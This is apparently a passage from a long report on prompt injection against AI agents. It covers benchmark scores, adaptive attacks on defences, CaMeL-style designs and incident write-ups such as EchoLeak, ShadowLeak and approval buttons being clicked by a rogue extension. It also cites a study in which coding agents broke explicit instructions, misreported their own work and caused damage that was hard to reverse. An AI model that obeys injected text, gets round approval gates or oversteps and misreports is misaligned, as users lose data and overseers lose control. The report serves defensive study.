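For the mail assistant in the earlier example, the user task would be to write the summary, and the injection task would be to forward ten messages to a stranger. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks its answer and the simulated mailbox. The researchers didn't want a language model to score the results, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the model scoring it.

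AgentDojo reports three scores. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The *targeted attack success rate* is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. Testers need to measure both utility and attack success, because an agent that refused to open any email would resist every attack but be useless. For the same reason, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measures the usefulness of filters, using the *false positive rate*, the share of clean content that a filter wrongly flags.

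The original scores, from 2024, are now out of date. The best models at the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. When a simple injected message told OpenAI's GPT-4o to do the attacker's task first, the attack succeeded in nearly half of the test cases. The success rate depended heavily on the environment and reached 92% in the Slack tasks. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

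The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 task combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent therefore can't do well on AgentDyn by ignoring everything its tools return, just as a coding agent can't ignore a project's README file.

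### What developers report for recent models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan runs public *red-teaming* competitions, in which people try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, and builds the benchmark from attacks that worked against several models. The current set has about 1,800 attacks meant to make agents steal data, destroy it, compromise a system or move money.

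The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both cards date from early September, and both companies have released updated models since.

| Model | Tools | Attacks | Attempts | Protection against injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, computer control, other tools | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | No specific safeguards | 0.1% |
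| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, computer control, other tools | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No specific safeguards | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Computer control only | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No specific safeguards | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer control, other tools | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not broken down | OpenAI's automated attacker | 1 | Not stated | 0.21% |
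| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding | Gray Swan's trained attacker | 1 (average of 200) | Probes off | 9.26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding | Gray Swan's trained attacker | 1 (average of 200) | Probes on | 2.05% |

Anthropic's "probes" inspect the results of tool calls and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. The Gray Swan results for Claude come from tests without these probes but with the classifiers that block dangerous cyber and biology requests.

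In coding tests of Fable 5.1, only 0.3% of the benchmark's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, while Gray Swan's trained attacker succeeded on 9.26% of single attempts. The benchmark replays attacks that people wrote earlier for other models. Gray Swan's attacker is software trained against older Claude models on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic considers this test deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real one wouldn't know the exact setting and would risk detection with each attempt. That is fair, but the attacker might have succeeded more often if Gray Swan had also trained it against Fable 5.1.

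Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted the trained attacker much better than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic calls its "most robust Fable-class model to date". With thinking on and probes off, the attack success rate was 2.68% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Sonnet 5. A business that chose Fable 5.1 as a coding agent because of Anthropic's description could have had a more resistant model from the same company. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* similarly criticises the previous card for reporting a decline in resistance to prompt injection "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

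### One attempt or many

Attackers can usually try more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that resists 99% of attacks has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts.

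Real attempts are often not independent. With probes on, the trained attacker made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 40 scenarios, and 2.05% of all attempts succeeded. The formula predicts at least one success in about 39 of the scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18, with its successes concentrated in the easier ones. For example, if attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, the average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in about 43% of scenarios instead of 63%.

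An older result shows the same pattern. The technology news site VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 during computer control succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within the first 50.

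Attempts can also depend on each other because an attacker can learn from each failure. This improves the chance of success on the next attempt, so a formula based on the first attempt will underestimate the risk. Detection reduces the chance of later success if the developer notices the early attempts and blocks the account or the website behind them.

An attacker can also send the same email to many people. Gray Swan's benchmark attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1, or 0.07%. At that rate, an email sent to a million users' assistants would hijack about 700 of them on average. This average holds even if one assistant's being hijacked makes it more likely that others are too. But if the same wording tends to work on every copy of a model or on none, most mass emails would hijack no assistants and a few would hijack a great many at once.

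### Why the figures are hard to compare

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded about eight times as often against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as against Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The difference is probably real, since the same company supplied nearly the same attacks for both tests and Fable 5.1 had no safeguards specific to prompt injection. Its size is less certain, because Anthropic counts 1,804 attacks and OpenAI 1,810, and the companies ran their models with different protections. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, although the older model was about equally resistant.

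Participants in the competitions also tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets. OpenAI doesn't say in its card whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model it uses for comparison, was a target.

OpenAI's 0.21% is even harder to compare with other results. It comes from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built and also used to train Astra. Competitors can't run GPT-Red on their own models, and OpenAI's card doesn't break the result down by type of tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that an attack will succeed against a product in use.

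Even one company's scores can be hard to follow over time. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests, one of them for connectors, because its recent models get almost everything right. Anthropic has removed some older models from its comparison. Gray Swan also found that it had mislabelled some Claude 5 runs in Anthropic's earlier system cards as non-thinking when the models were using thinking. These changes are reasonable, but a reader who compares old and new cards may think a model has changed when the difference comes from the test.

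### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that testing defences against a fixed list of attacks is misleading. The researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

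Most of their attacks came from software that repeatedly proposed a text, scored how well it worked and used the best results to write the next one. Some results for prompt injection were:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
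| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against AgentDojo's standard attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%.

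Nasr and colleagues also held a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tests, the software succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one person succeeded in every case. Having many participants raised the human success rate, but a popular product also faces many attackers.

These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the software that attacked the filters received each filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email wouldn't normally have. But the results show that the original scores were poor evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust and can only fail to break it, so the effort behind the attack matters as much as the score. Anthropic now cites the study to explain why it uses attackers that refine their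 methods.

### Training the model

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks to teach it to ignore them. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of examples didn't protect against new attacks. In earlier research on image recognition, training worked better when software kept searching for new attacks while the model was learning.

OpenAI's use of GPT-Red resembles that second approach. GPT-Red attacks the model during training, and the model learns to resist while still completing legitimate tasks. GPT-Red's success rate with hidden instructions fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate over 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but the difference suggests that Astra has become especially good at resisting GPT-Red and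 has improved less against attacks written by people.

OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses to follow them, so training probably stops more attacks in everyday use than any other defence. Some attempts still succeed, and attackers can exploit this by trying repeatedly or by writing to many people.

### Can a filter recognise manipulation?

A filter scans incoming content for attacks before the model acts on it. OpenAI argues that filters can't be the main defence and puts more weight on limiting the damage. The most effective attacks use a plausible story, as the fake restructuring email did, and a filter often lacks the context needed to check whether the story is true.

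In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), Zendel, Levy and colleagues planted reviews on a page about local services, some of which made false safety claims about the attacker's competitors. The reviews contained no instructions to the model. Across several models, the false safety claims led the agent to recommend the attacker's business 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.0% for ordinary injected instructions. Protect AI's commercial filter stopped 46% of the ordinary injections and none of the false reviews. Lakera Guard, another commercial filter, stopped 84% of the injections and 22% of the false reviews, but also flagged 8% of the genuine reviews.

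The researchers then tested four publicly available browser agents. In each of 20 trials per kind of attack, each agent read a page with planted text and made a recommendation.

| Browser agent | Chose the attacker's business after false safety reviews | After ordinary injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
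| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

With only 20 trials, the true figure for Codex could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The test also ended at the recommendation, so it didn't measure whether an agent would make a booking. Still, it showed that an agent that resisted every injected instruction could be fooled by a lie. Comet and Codex would have scored perfectly on a test that used only instructions.

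In the researchers' controlled tests, telling the models to look for independent support before rejecting a business on safety grounds cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. Nobody had adapted the attack to this rule, however, and an attacker could respond by planting several sources that seem to confirm one another.

Filters can be useful without catching every attack. Anthropic's probes cut the trained attacker's success against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but still recommend filters as a limited part of a larger defence because they are easy to add and they stop unsophisticated attacks.

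In its submission to NIST, Anthropic argues for several layers of defence, including training, classifiers and permission prompts, because each can catch attacks that another misses. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. But similar filters tend to miss similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones, since a message that reads like a routine office note can get through all of them. Anthropic recommends combining different kinds of controls, such as a filter with a sandbox behind it, over adding more of the same kind.

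Extra filters also produce more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean emails, someone who receives 100 a day will get about one false warning daily, which adds to the prompts people already tend to ignore.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Some defences work without detecting the attack. The simplest is AgentDojo's *tool filter*, in which the model chooses its tools before reading any untrusted content. An agent asked to summarise emails would choose only the tool that reads them, so a hidden instruction couldn't make it send any. The filter reduced the 2024 attack success rate to 7.5%. It can't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, as in 17% of the test cases, or when the agent has to read something before it can tell which tools it needs.

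Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") goes further. It builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design and give an example in which an agent finds Bob's email address in a team channel and sends him a message about a meeting at three o'clock. CaMeL would handle it like this:

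1. The *privileged* model receives the user's request but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a plan as a short program: read the channel, find Bob's address, send him the message.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the messages to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. This model can return only a value of the type the plan asks for, in this case an email address.
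4. The interpreter labels the value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from that value keeps the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and its labels against security policies, which are rules written in code. It then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling any AI assistant to forward the user's whole mailbox. The quarantined model might be fooled, but it can't call a tool or change the plan, and the plan has no step for forwarding the mailbox. The attacker's best option is to make the quarantined model return the attacker's email address. The label shows that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy can stop the message. Without such a policy, the attacker would receive the note about the meeting.

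*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this guarantee for a planner like CaMeL's. In its example, the injected text can't alter the subject or body of an email, but the recipient's address remains untrusted because it came from the attacker's text. This kind of guarantee holds however clever the attack is, provided that the labels are correct, the policies are suitable and the user's request is trustworthy. CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's internal test, described earlier, in which an employee pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code.

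*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds it much more secure on the same benchmark than the tool filter, Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues didn't include CaMeL among the 12 defences they tested, and five of these researchers helped to design it. An independent attempt to break CaMeL with adapted attacks would be valuable, particularly one aimed at its labels and policies.

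### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its performance "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* refers to a comparatively modest loss. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, attribute the loss to CaMeL's planner having to anticipate every step, whereas most agents revise their plan after reading a result. CaMeL is also significantly slower than filters or special prompts, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because the model has to write a program instead of a short tool call.

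How much a fixed plan limits an assistant probably depends on the task. The assistant can easily plan in advance how to send Bob the time of a meeting, but if it's asked to deal with everything in an inbox, it can't know what to do until it has read the emails. A fixed plan would be least useful for open-ended requests like this, which OpenAI already warns users about.

CaMeL also can't guarantee that the information it returns is true. In the earlier mail example, the hidden line couldn't make the assistant forward any messages, but it could make the quarantined model leave the invoice out of its summary. False reviews could still affect a recommendation. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this limit of such designs in 2024, using the example of a hotel listing containing an instruction to recommend that hotel.

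CaMeL also needs someone to write its policies. Nikolaou and colleagues note that it checks each tool call separately, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole task, such as a requirement that the agent eventually resolve or pass on every security incident it opens. It may also carry out most of a long plan before reaching a step that a policy forbids. Their extension checks the whole plan before the agent runs any of it, though it may reject some safe plans. A more basic problem, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), is that some features of the restricted Python used for CaMeL's plans make it difficult to prove where information can flow.

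Stanley and colleagues propose a different design, GAAP, which lets the agent revise its plan. GAAP tracks each piece of the user's private data, requests permission the first time the agent tries to share it with a particular recipient, and stores the answer for later tasks. In their tests, it blocked every attempt to disclose private data and reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 10%. GAAP doesn't require a trustworthy prompt, but it protects only confidentiality, so a hijacked agent could still delete a file or book the wrong flight.

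GAAP analyses calls to tools with clearly defined inputs, such as a mail service or an airline's booking system. Coding agents often write their own shell scripts instead, which Stanley and colleagues say makes it harder to work out what an agent is sending and to whom. Codex and Claude Code therefore still depend heavily on sandboxes and limits on network access.

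## Records of deployed systems: incidents and usage logs

Simulated mailboxes and staged attacks can't show how often agents do harm in everyday use. Public evidence about live products comes mainly from security researchers' reports of flaws and from studies of people's sessions with coding agents. All four attacks in the table were demonstrations, and none of the reports identifies a victim. The only actual damage listed came from coding agents that nobody had attacked.

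| Case | Tools involved | Safeguard that failed | Developer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025) | Search across email and work files | A filter for injected instructions, then limits on links and images | Fixed in May 2025, with a public advisory in June | Demonstration |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT deep research, 2025) | Gmail connector and web browsing | The model's training, then restrictions on suspicious addresses | Fixed in early August 2025, acknowledged in September | Demonstration |
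| Forged clicks (Claude in Chrome, 2026) | Browser control in the user's own accounts | No check that a person had started the task | Closed the report; no patch by July 14 | Demonstration |
| ThisBash (Claude Dispatch, 2026) | Commands on the user's computer | Approval buttons that a browser extension could click | Accepted the report and decided to retire the feature | Demonstration |
| Accidental damage (several coding agents, 2024–2026) | Command line, version control, outside services | The user's own instructions | Not recorded | 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse |

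### Two emails that leaked data

In both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the attacker sends an email and waits for the assistant to read it, as in the earlier mail example with the courier's message.

Researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot could search a user's email and files but couldn't send email on its own, so it had no obvious way to send data to an attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attack used an image instead. The attacker sent the user an email that instructed Copilot to include an image in its answer and put confidential information in the image's web address. When the user's app loaded the image, it sent that information to the attacker. The user didn't have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

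Microsoft had three safeguards against this kind of leak. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The app also blocked images from unapproved domains, but one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from other sites on request. Anthropic had the same problem with Cowork's list of allowed domains. Layering the safeguards didn't help much here because the researchers could work on each one in turn.

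Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Aim reported several versions of the attack to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. In its advisory, which exploitDog reproduces in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft states that customers don't need to do anything and lists the flaw as not exploited.

Microsoft evidently knew about this kind of risk, since it had built a classifier for it. *Trust No AI* (2024), published the month before Aim's discovery, describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a malicious email made the assistant gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Customers who had read about it would have known that emails could be dangerous to Copilot, but not that the newer safeguards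 had gaps.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes the fake restructuring email discussed earlier, which OpenAI says worked half the time in testing. OpenAI doesn't name the researchers who reported the attack, but the email and the user's request match those in *ShadowLeak*. Radware tested deep research with access to Gmail and the web. The agent read the email, found an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox, and sent them to the researchers' server.

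The model refused Radware's first, more direct requests. Even after the researchers got it to comply, other restrictions on suspicious addresses often stopped the data from leaving. The researchers kept revising the email until, by their account, it worked every time. Neither Radware nor OpenAI reports how many trials it ran. Radware also used several versions of the email, so its 100% and OpenAI's 50% could both be correct.

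Radware noticed that ChatGPT restricted the addresses of images in its answers, but found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open itself. OpenAI now applies Safe Url to page visits in deep research, which should at least narrow this gap. OpenAI fixed the flaw about seven weeks after Radware's report, without telling Radware, and marked the report as resolved on September 3.

OpenAI's warnings about plugins and about open-ended email requests, described earlier, would have helped users only in a general way. Radware did use an open-ended request in its test, asking the agent to "read and check every source" on a topic. But users could not have learned from either warning that deep research could send private data to an address it had found in an email.

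An agent in a browser is exposed to every page it opens as well as to email. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, said that hidden code on a website could trick the agent in Perplexity's Comet into following malicious instructions, according to *Anthropic launches a Claude AI agent that lives in Chrome*, a copy of a TechCrunch article. Brave described a vulnerability and did not report a theft. Comet's users had little other information about the agent's safety, since Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests of it at the end of that year.

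### Programs that passed as the user

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension could start any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked a button on claude.ai. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold Security had found the extension didn't check whether a person had clicked. Any other extension that could run code on claude.ai could therefore start the tasks that read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google Doc, without having to deceive the model. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately.

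The limit of nine tasks was a partial fix for an earlier problem. In April, another security company, LayerX, had found that an extension with no special permissions could give Claude any instructions. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside programs to the fixed list. When Manifold reported the forged clicks on May 21, Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold found the same code in the version released on July 7, eight releases later, and The Hacker News confirmed this by unpacking that version.

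The flaw was in the scaffold, and Manifold could reproduce it whichever Claude model was running. The prompt injection scores in Anthropic's system cards would not have revealed it. The classifier that now reviews Claude's actions might not stop it either, because a task started by a forged click would look like the user's own request. Anthropic's August announcement of the extension's general release doesn't mention Manifold's findings, so readers can't tell whether the company had fixed the flaw.

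Anthropic's safety page for the extension warns of hidden instructions in websites, emails and documents, but not of other browser extensions. A user who followed its advice to keep a separate browser profile, without access to sensitive accounts, would have put less at risk. The page also says that users remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, but it doesn't say who is responsible if another program started the task.

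*ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, Forever Security, November 2026) describes a similar weakness with worse consequences. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. Weizman found that an extension with control of claude.ai could send instructions through Dispatch as if it were the user. In the demonstration, four prompts got Claude to install a package that opened the computer's calculator. Claude hesitated to install the unfamiliar package, but did so after another message, supposedly from the user, offered reassurance.

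The attack also clicked the "Allow" buttons automatically. An approval gate can't protect the user if an attacker can give the approval, and in Dispatch the instructions and the approvals went through the same web page. The malicious extension didn't have to be on the computer that ran the commands. If an employee had signed in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, an extension on their home computer could have run commands on the laptop.

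Anthropic accepted Weizman's report in May and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman writes that Cowork sessions and Claude Code's Remote Control feature allow the same attack, but hasn't yet published the details.

Both attacks work only if the user has installed a malicious extension, which could already do serious damage inside the browser. An agent extends the possible damage to anything it can access.

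Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported in July that a flaw in the builder could have let attackers create malicious agents through a single phishing link. Training a model to resist hidden instructions would probably not help much against an attack that begins with a person clicking a link.

### Damage without an attacker

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, drawn from 1,639 code repositories. About a third of the sessions used Claude Code. More than half came from agents in code editors, mostly ones unidentified in the logs. All the developers had made their logs public.

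The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They then ran it again to discard episodes that the log didn't support, which removed nearly half and left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editors | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
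| Misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

(The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode can involve several problems.)

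In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't yet committed. In another, an agent finalised a release without confirmation. In most of the 11, an agent crossed a limit the developer had explicitly set.

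The figure of 11 is uncertain because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. If the figure is roughly right, serious damage occurred in about one session in 1,900. At that rate, a single developer would rarely encounter it, but a product with millions of sessions would have many cases.

Anthropic warns Claude Code's users about the underlying risk and advises them to keep lasting rules in a separate file so that Claude Code doesn't lose them during a long session. The logs suggest that this advice addresses the smaller problem, since Tang and colleagues attribute 4.3% of episodes to lost context and 36.5% to an agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received.

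Technical limits are more reliable than instructions for preventing serious damage. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses a database incident in which the live data and the recovery data were exposed to the same failure. Jarmak notes that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. A backup that the agent's credentials can't access would survive even if the agent ignored every instruction.

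### What usage logs measure

Tang and colleagues report that the agent corrected 91% of problems with a logged outcome after the developer objected, and only 3% without prompting. They conclude that safety depends heavily on developers paying attention. The figure is weak evidence for this conclusion, though the conclusion may be true. The researchers counted only episodes in which a developer objected, which excludes mistakes the agent fixed before anyone complained. Also, only 9.3% of episodes have a logged outcome.

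The rate of problems per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of those problems. This suggests that agents have improved faster at writing code than at staying within limits, although the mix of tools and tasks also changed over the period. Because the overall rate fell, the growing share doesn't mean that agents broke instructions more often.

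Problems occurred about 13 times per 100 developer messages in code editors and about 5 times per 100 on the command line. But when command-line agents caused damage, it reached outside systems in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for editors. People tend to give command-line agents larger jobs, which may explain the difference as much as the tool itself does.

The results also depend heavily on what researchers count as a problem. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Baumann and colleagues, who found that users in command-line sessions pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. That is about eight times the problem rate that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, even though the two studies used many of the same logs.

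Anthropic can study far more sessions than outside researchers, including private ones. Its figures on approval prompts, described earlier, indicate that users give Claude Code a lot of autonomy. Together with Baumann's 41%, they suggest that people mostly object to an agent's work after it is done. By then, users can usually still fix a badly written function, but it is too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

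Anthropic's finding that Claude checks in more often on complex tasks is harder to interpret because the company's summary doesn't give the rates, and the rate for complex tasks might be 2% or 40%.

Neither kind of study is suited to detecting prompt injection. Developers can't object to attacks they don't notice, and none of the seven problems that Tang and colleagues describe involves an agent following an outsider's instructions.

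### Is prompt injection becoming more common?

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that had broken agents within about ten days. Both reports are reasons for concern, but neither measures how often attacks succeed, because they cover tools in development and published research.

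Anthropic says it trains Claude partly on attacks discovered through "real-world monitoring", and OpenAI says the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people use to deceive one another. Neither statement gives the number of attempts, successes or affected users.

Several groups keep records that might seem to fill this gap, but they count different things.

| Who keeps the record | What they count | Why the count could mislead |
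|---|---|---|
| Security researchers | Flaws they have demonstrated | It rises when more people look for flaws |
| Developers that publish CVEs | Flaws they choose to disclose | It penalises companies that disclose more |
| OECD | Incidents and hazards in news articles | It can include flaws that nobody exploited |
| Developers that monitor their own services | Attacks they detect | They rarely publish totals |

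Comparing Microsoft and Anthropic by their CVE counts would reflect their disclosure policies as well as their security. Microsoft assigned CVE numbers to EchoLeak and to another Copilot flaw (*CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*), although customers had nothing to install for either. The Hacker News found no CVE or advisory from Anthropic for the flaws in Claude in Chrome.

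Severity scores for the same vulnerability also vary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish government record, also lists 9.3, but since that is Microsoft's own score, it probably isn't an independent assessment.

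The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) classifies ShadowLeak as an incident, although it says "no exploitation was confirmed". The page's rationale, labelled as AI-generated, is that the flaw could have led directly to harm. By that standard, almost any serious flaw would be an incident, and the total could rise just because researchers were finding more flaws. By contrast, the monitor would presumably include a developer's deleted files only if a journalist wrote about them.

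Attempts at prompt injection are probably increasing, because more people use agents and agents can access more accounts. No public count establishes how fast they are increasing or how many succeed.

### Who could find out

Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak may well be correct, but customers have to trust it. It is even harder for outsiders to check whether anyone exploited ShadowLeak, because the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, and neither the user's browser nor an employer's network monitoring would have recorded it. Only OpenAI could have searched for earlier attacks, and Radware doesn't say in its account whether OpenAI did.

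Outsiders can check more when the software runs on the user's computer. Reporters at The Hacker News could confirm the flaw in Claude in Chrome because every user downloads the extension's code. They could also show that Anthropic's internal record of a fix, marked "resolved" before June 9, didn't match the version customers had in July. Nobody outside OpenAI could compare deep research before and after its August 2025 fix in this way.

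Researchers also tend to find the problems they look for. Radware was developing a product to protect agents when it published ShadowLeak, and security companies have more to gain from reporting a dramatic data leak than from reporting that an agent deleted its own user's files. Tang and colleagues found the deletions because they were studying ordinary work. There may be other harms that neither group has looked for, such as misleading summaries caused by hidden instructions.

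Developers could make these records much more useful without revealing how an attack works. For each serious flaw, they could publish which tool it involved, when they fixed it, how far back they searched their logs for earlier attacks, and how many affected users they found. Even a count of zero would be informative if readers knew how thoroughly the developer had searched.

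## Laws and standards: what developers must disclose

The two main laws on advanced AI models are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both mainly regulate models, and neither requires developers to publish a history of their tools' flaws and fixes. Much of the information these laws require goes to a regulator, so a developer that has published little may have disclosed much more privately.

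| Rule | What the developer must disclose | Who receives it | Does it reach the scaffold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation | AI Office on request; businesses that build on the model | Partly |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of training data | Everyone | No |
| EU Code of Practice, most advanced models | Risk assessment, safeguards, system prompt | AI Office | Where it affects the model's risks |
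| EU Code of Practice, most advanced models | Serious incidents | AI Office and national authorities | Where it contributed to the incident |
| SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Everyone | Not explicitly |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | A California state office | Not explicitly |

### The EU's rules for models

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, have applied since August 2, 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include the power to demand information and recall models, took effect a year later.

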